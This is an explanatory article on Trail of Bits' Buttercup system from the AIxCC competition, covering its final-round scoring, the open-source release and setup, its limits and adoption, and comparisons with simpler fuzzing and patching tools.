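Buttercup probably wouldn't have won even without the halt. Only nine of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities came after phase 3, according to the paper's tables. At 12 points each, they were worth at most 108 points. Correctly judging the six SARIF reports that also came after phase 3 could have added 6 points in total, and including the three that described real vulnerabilities in bundles could have added 3 points each. That makes 123 points, well short of Team Atlanta's 173-point lead over Buttercup. Vulnerabilities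 that the organisers hadn't planted could have added more, but the 25 that the finalists found all came from phases 2 and 3.

This limit leaves out anything Buttercup lost during phase 3 itself, which matters if the Wireshark scan caused the crash. The paper is also inconsistent about when some challenges appeared. One passage places systemd, a program that manages Linux services, and shadowsocks-libev in phases 3 to 7, but the detailed tables put both in phase 2. Together they had nine vulnerabilities, so if both had come after the halt, the limit would rise to about 239 points and Buttercup could in theory have won. The tables are probably right, because they are more specific and agree with one another.

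Buttercup would also have been unlikely to get close to full marks. In the first three phases it earned at most about a third of the points available for planted vulnerabilities and SARIF reports. At that rate, the last four phases would have brought it about 40 more points. It might have done somewhat better, because the organisers designed most of the Wireshark bugs to be easy to find and to test patching instead. The halt probably made Buttercup look cheaper, since it apparently sent no model queries during those four phases, which had few vulnerabilities to find.

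## The open-source release and its use since August 2025

Trail of Bits published Buttercup's code on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the results. The code is in three repositories, two of which contain exactly what the company submitted for the semifinal (Buttercup 1.0) and the final (Buttercup 2.0). DARPA had made publication a condition of taking part, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to both versions of every finalist's system.

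These two versions have little practical use today. They depend on competition servers that have shut down, and Trail of Bits doesn't maintain them. The company also warned in its slides that the code "isn't terribly user friendly".

The third repository holds standalone Buttercup, the version for ordinary users. Brown told OpenSSF that the team built it in the month between submitting the final version and DEF CON. The team removed the links to DARPA's infrastructure and scaled the system down to run on a laptop, but kept the option of running it across many servers.

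Buttercup is licensed under AGPL-3.0, according to Trail of Bits' GitHub page. Anyone may use and change the code, but a company that distributes a modified version, or lets outsiders use one over a network, must offer those recipients or users the modified source code under the same licence. A company can scan its own private code without publishing anything, but it would be harder to build a closed commercial product on Buttercup.

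### Running the standalone version

The repository's introductory page, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup Cyber Reasoning System (CRS)*, lists minimum requirements of 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of free disk space. Buttercup runs best on Linux with an Intel or AMD processor but also runs on Macs. The user needs a key that gives Buttercup access to a paid account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One key is enough, but Buttercup works best with models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

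One command installs Buttercup, prompts for the keys and helps the user configure the system, which has a built-in spending limit. Another starts its components on the user's machine. A third sends it a demonstration task, a copy of the image library libpng with a planted vulnerability. Buttercup fuzzes the library, writes a patch, and shows the PoV and the patch in the browser. Trail of Bits says this takes less than ten minutes. The user then has to shut Buttercup down with a fourth command, or it may keep spending money on models.

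The demonstration mainly shows that the installation works. Trail of Bits doesn't appear to have published any measurements of how well the standalone version performs on unfamiliar projects. Buttercup's results in the final came from a version that ran on a cluster of servers and cost an average of $825 per scored challenge.

Disk space could be a problem for the largest projects. Zhang and colleagues give the size of each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses as over 20 GB in one place and 455 MB in another. The smaller figure is probably right, because 47 harnesses of 455 MB come to about 21 GB, and the larger figure looks like the total. If so, Wireshark might fit on the minimum disk, depending on how many builds Buttercup keeps. The estimate of 1 TB was also probably far too high, which weakens the theory that Wireshark caused Buttercup to halt in the final.

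### What the OSS-Fuzz requirement excludes

Before Buttercup could scan the photo program, its owner would have to prepare it for OSS-Fuzz by writing a recipe for the build environment, a script that compiles the program, and at least one harness. OSS-Fuzz already covers over 1,000 open-source projects, so somebody has done this work for many well-known programs. The same format works for private code, and Brown hoped companies would run Buttercup on theirs.

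Buttercup doesn't write harnesses, so it can only search code that existing harnesses reach. If the photo program's only harness opens pictures and never draws thumbnails, Buttercup can't find a bug in the thumbnail code. The repository lists only C and Java as supported languages, which excludes projects written in Python or Rust, although Trail of Bits' product page advertises "many languages".

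The approach also misses many bugs that cause no crash. For example, if the photo program let one user open another user's private album, it would still run normally, and a sanitizer that detects memory errors would not flag the bug.

Even eligible projects may have few easy bugs left, because Google fuzzes the projects in OSS-Fuzz continuously and has probably caught many of the bugs that ordinary fuzzing finds quickly. To find more, Buttercup would have to rely on the inputs its language models generate.

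### Maintenance and adoption

Brown said that Trail of Bits would keep a significant part of its $3 million prize to pay for maintenance. Within about a month of the release, the company had made quite a few updates and accepted some small outside contributions. Buttercup's GitHub page later showed an update on 16 February 2026. It also showed 1,484 stars, up from about 1,250 when Brown spoke, though stars are bookmarks and measure interest better than use.

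Buttercup has received more upkeep than most finalists' code. In slides for a talk, Chin (2026), a member of Team Atlanta, described the seven systems as "largely unmaintained" and marked only two as active.

DARPA and ARPA-H also offered each team $200,000 to integrate its system into critical software. Trail of Bits invited owners of suitable code to get in touch, but it doesn't appear to have announced any integration since. It promised more posts analysing the results, but its post about winning second place was still the newest in its blog series on the contest.

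Trail of Bits doesn't appear to have published any vulnerabilities that standalone Buttercup found in real projects. The product page lists a webinar, a workshop and a conference talk from autumn 2025, but no discoveries. Other finalists have reported many. According to Woeste, the team behind FuzzingBrain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers confirmed 43 of them. Team 42-b3yond-6ug found 22, including 12 in the Linux kernel and related components. Channel Dive reported that Theori's system has found flaws in Redis, Python, Linux and other projects.

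More than a year without a publicly reported find suggests that few people use Buttercup for serious bug hunting, although companies may have used it privately without publishing the results. Trail of Bits itself may not use it this way. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) described a large campaign with OpenAI to fix open-source software. The company credited its own engineers, project maintainers and models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber with finding hundreds of bugs and submitting 64 proposed code changes in the first week.

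Buttercup's components may get more use than the full system. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the finalists' code and found three obstacles to reuse. Every team had built its own version of the same basic services, the systems depended on the competition's cloud setup, and components were hard to extract and use elsewhere. Buttercup's standalone release largely removed its dependence on that cloud setup, but a researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzer with Buttercup's patcher would still have had to rebuild one inside the other.

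OSS-CRS is a framework that runs parts of different systems together on one machine and limits how much each may spend. It became an OpenSSF project in April 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026). By August, Chin and colleagues had adapted components from every finalist.

OpenSSF's list of available components includes the part of Buttercup that writes seeds. It doesn't include the patcher, which Brown considered the project's biggest success and which OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* marks as planned. The published discoveries made with OSS-CRS, which Woeste puts at 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, came from Atlantis.

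All this makes it hard to judge the company's claim, in its results post, that Buttercup was "production-ready for automated vulnerability discovery". Zhang and colleagues were more cautious about the finalists' systems. They noted that the systems had hundreds of dollars available per challenge, while small teams need something cheap that runs on one machine. Open-source projects also need a way to pay for models and an established process for getting from a discovered bug to an accepted patch.

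Standalone Buttercup meets the first need, at least in principle, but it can't supply the process. That process matters because, according to Woeste's account of the real bugs from the final, some of the 27 candidate issues that the security company Ada Logics reproduced turned out not to be security problems. Apache POI warns its users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so an input that causes one isn't considered a vulnerability. Anyone who runs Buttercup has to make such judgements before reporting anything, or leave them to the affected project's maintainers.

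### Simpler tools on the same vulnerabilities

Zhang and colleagues' parallel fuzzers found 34 of the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities without using language models. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

For patching, they tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. They gave it a PoV and the sanitizer's output for each vulnerability, and it correctly patched 33 for a total of about $120. A small specialised agent called MultiRetrieval patched 31 with the same model. Buttercup had patched 19 in the final.

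The comparison favors the simpler tools because Zhang and colleagues ran them under ideal conditions to gauge how hard each vulnerability was. They ran the fuzzers only on harnesses that could reach a planted bug. In the final, Buttercup had to divide its machines among several projects at once, some with dozens of harnesses, without knowing where the bugs were. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted vulnerability.

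Claude Code started with a PoV for every vulnerability, while Buttercup could patch only those it had found itself. Buttercup patched 19 of the 28 it found (68%), a higher share than Claude Code's 33 of 63 (52%), but the ones it found may have been easier to fix. The simpler tools also had three runs each, and a vulnerability counted as solved if any run succeeded. Reviewers then manually removed wrong patches that had passed the automatic checks. Submitting such patches in the final could have lost points. Neither of the simpler tools had to recognise duplicates or decide what to work on next.

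Together, the finalists also found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzers missed. Of these, 15 were in delta scans, where a model could read the recent changes and write an input to target them. Others required inputs in a strict format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form, or data compressed with zlib. If a fuzzer changes a few bytes of compressed data, it usually just makes the file unreadable. The models avoided this problem by writing programs that generate the inputs.

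The finalists also correctly patched 16 vulnerabilities that neither Claude Code nor MultiRetrieval did, while Claude Code or MultiRetrieval patched nine that no finalist did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the finalists' failures on those nine to missing PoVs, time pressure and crashes, since most finalists had comparable patching agents.

They conclude that a system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Nobody entered such a system, so this is an estimate, but it is believable. Buttercup took second place even though it apparently halted.

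### Newer models and Buttercup's design

Brown recalled that when work on Buttercup began, the team was using GPT-3.5 and mostly typed questions into a chat window. Systems of several cooperating agents were almost unheard of, so the team had to build its own. Brown said that newer reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI now do some of the same work themselves, because they try to break a large problem down before solving it.

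Brown took this as confirmation that the team had been right from the start. It also means that part of Buttercup may no longer be necessary. The *PatchBench* results also suggest this, since general-purpose agents beat the AIxCC systems when using the same model.

General models have also begun to find bugs that Buttercup isn't built to look for. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free models and no coding experience. More than 40,000 websites used the plugin. WordPress plugins are mostly written in PHP, which Buttercup doesn't support.

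Anthropic has tested four ways of using AI to find logic bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing without necessarily crashing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the tests found new flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, and other software. Brown told Channel Dive that automated tools can "push their boundaries more" as AI gets better at understanding context.

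The work of better models still needs checking. Trail of Bits warned in June 2026 that the new models were flooding maintainers with reports, many of them plausible but false. A PoV helps because a maintainer can run it and see the crash. OSS-CRS keeps this kind of check from the older design. It lets users plug in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex as the patcher, and gives the agent standard commands to rebuild the program, rerun the PoV and run the project's tests.

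Those checks still let bad patches through. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the program's behavior otherwise unchanged. Both models had a low success rate. Some patches blocked only one of several ways to reach the bug, and others passed the tests without fixing the cause.

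The six cases were deliberately hard, so the models would probably do better on a missing length check like the one in the photo program. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend giving models only tightly constrained tasks and having the results reviewed by engineers who know the code. Buttercup's small, fixed tasks provide some of that constraint, but the review is up to whoever runs the system.
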